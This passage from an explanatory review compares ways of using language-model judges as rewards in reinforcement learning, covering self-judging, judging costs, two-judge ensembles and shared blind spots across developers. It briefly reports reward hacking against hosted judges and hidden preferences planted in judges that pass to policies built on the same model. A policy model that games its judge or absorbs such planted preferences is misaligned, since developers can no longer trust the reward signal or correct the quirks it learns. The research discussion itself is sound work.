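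Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time. On a writing benchmark, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 preferred that policy's writing in 69.3%, 65.4% and 59.2% of comparisons. They preferred the writing of a policy trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric in only 61.1%, 53.9% and 51.7%. Most results for LLM judges rely on other LLM judges, so the human evaluation makes this evidence stronger than most.

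The method also raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. But the group built its 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so people outside the model supplied part of the signal. In the fiction results, GPT-5.2's preference for the trained policy ranged from 51.4% to 72.1% across three random orders of the criteria. Larger models gained more from judging themselves, with win rates rising from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

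If a self-judge favors all of its own writing equally, the bonus cancels out in GRPO because the policy writes every response in a group, but a preference for some of those responses over others does not cancel. *Who Judges Matters* cites research linking self-preference to text that a model finds predictable. A self-judge with this bias would reward the policy's most typical responses and make its output less varied. In Motwani's experiments, the fixed-rubric policy ended with 73% of its initial entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, while the policy with changing criteria kept 93%. Motwani's group attributes the difference to the changing criteria and the pairwise rewards.

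Factual errors are harder to correct. If the starting model has learned a false medical claim, the policy will tend to repeat it and the frozen judge will tend to accept it. Kim and Choi planted hidden preferences in judges, and these passed only to policies built on the same model as the judge. Goel's group found more direct evidence for using a different model as supervisor. In 180 training runs in which a larger model learned from a smaller one's labels, the larger model tended to improve more when the two made different mistakes. The partial correlation between similarity and gain was −0.35, controlling for the difference in accuracy. These runs used supervised fine-tuning on language tasks, so the effect in reinforcement learning could differ.

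Motwani's main experiments varied the criteria and the form of the reward but kept the same judge, so they don't show what an outside judge would have added. In mathematics, Aggarwal's group found that a policy improved when it judged its own outputs, but a larger model from the same family was a better judge. This suggests self-judging can be worthwhile when a stronger judge is too expensive, though neither group measured the harm from blind spots that the policy and judge share.

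### Cost, independence and evidence

The dollar figures in the table are the judging fees for 6,400 responses in the medical runs by Liu's group.

| Option | Cost of judging | Independence | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted judge | $0.99 for gpt-4o-mini, $18.42 for GPT-4o | None within a run | Many experiments, with both useful gains and reward hacking |
| Plain average of two judges | Fees for both | About 1.4 judges if r is 0.4 | Below the best single judge in medicine and science |
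| Weighting and dropping with two judges | $4.46 | Can filter out mistakes that only one judge makes | One 4-billion-parameter policy, with a clear gain only in medicine |
| Frozen copy of the policy | No outside fees, but up to 364 comparisons per prompt | No outside supplier, but the same initial blind spots | People preferred the trained policy's stories, with no test against an outside judge |

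The 364 comparisons come from 28 pairs of stories on each of 13 criteria, once every criterion is active. A judge that rates each story once on a whole rubric needs only eight verdicts. Two hosted judges add little delay by comparison. They took about two seconds per batch rather than one second, and querying both at the same time could shorten this.

GPT-4o alone cost four times as much as the pair and produced a worse policy, which scored 33.5% on HealthBench, so two cheap judges can be better value than one expensive judge. Li and colleagues similarly found that, in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but less redundant ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Finding the right replacements required human labels, an expense that judging fees don't include.

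Combining judges protects a single run, but it doesn't necessarily make developers less dependent on the same judges. If twenty developers all train with DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini, a mistake that both judges make can reach all twenty policies. If each developer used a different single judge, each policy would be more exposed to its own judge's quirks, but fewer policies would learn the same quirks.

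Self-judging similarly spreads the dependence only as widely as the policies differ. DeepSeek's judge is separate from other laboratories' judges because DeepSeek trained the underlying model itself. But if twenty university groups each used a frozen copy of a Qwen policy as the judge, all twenty judges would come from one model family. This is realistic, since nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.
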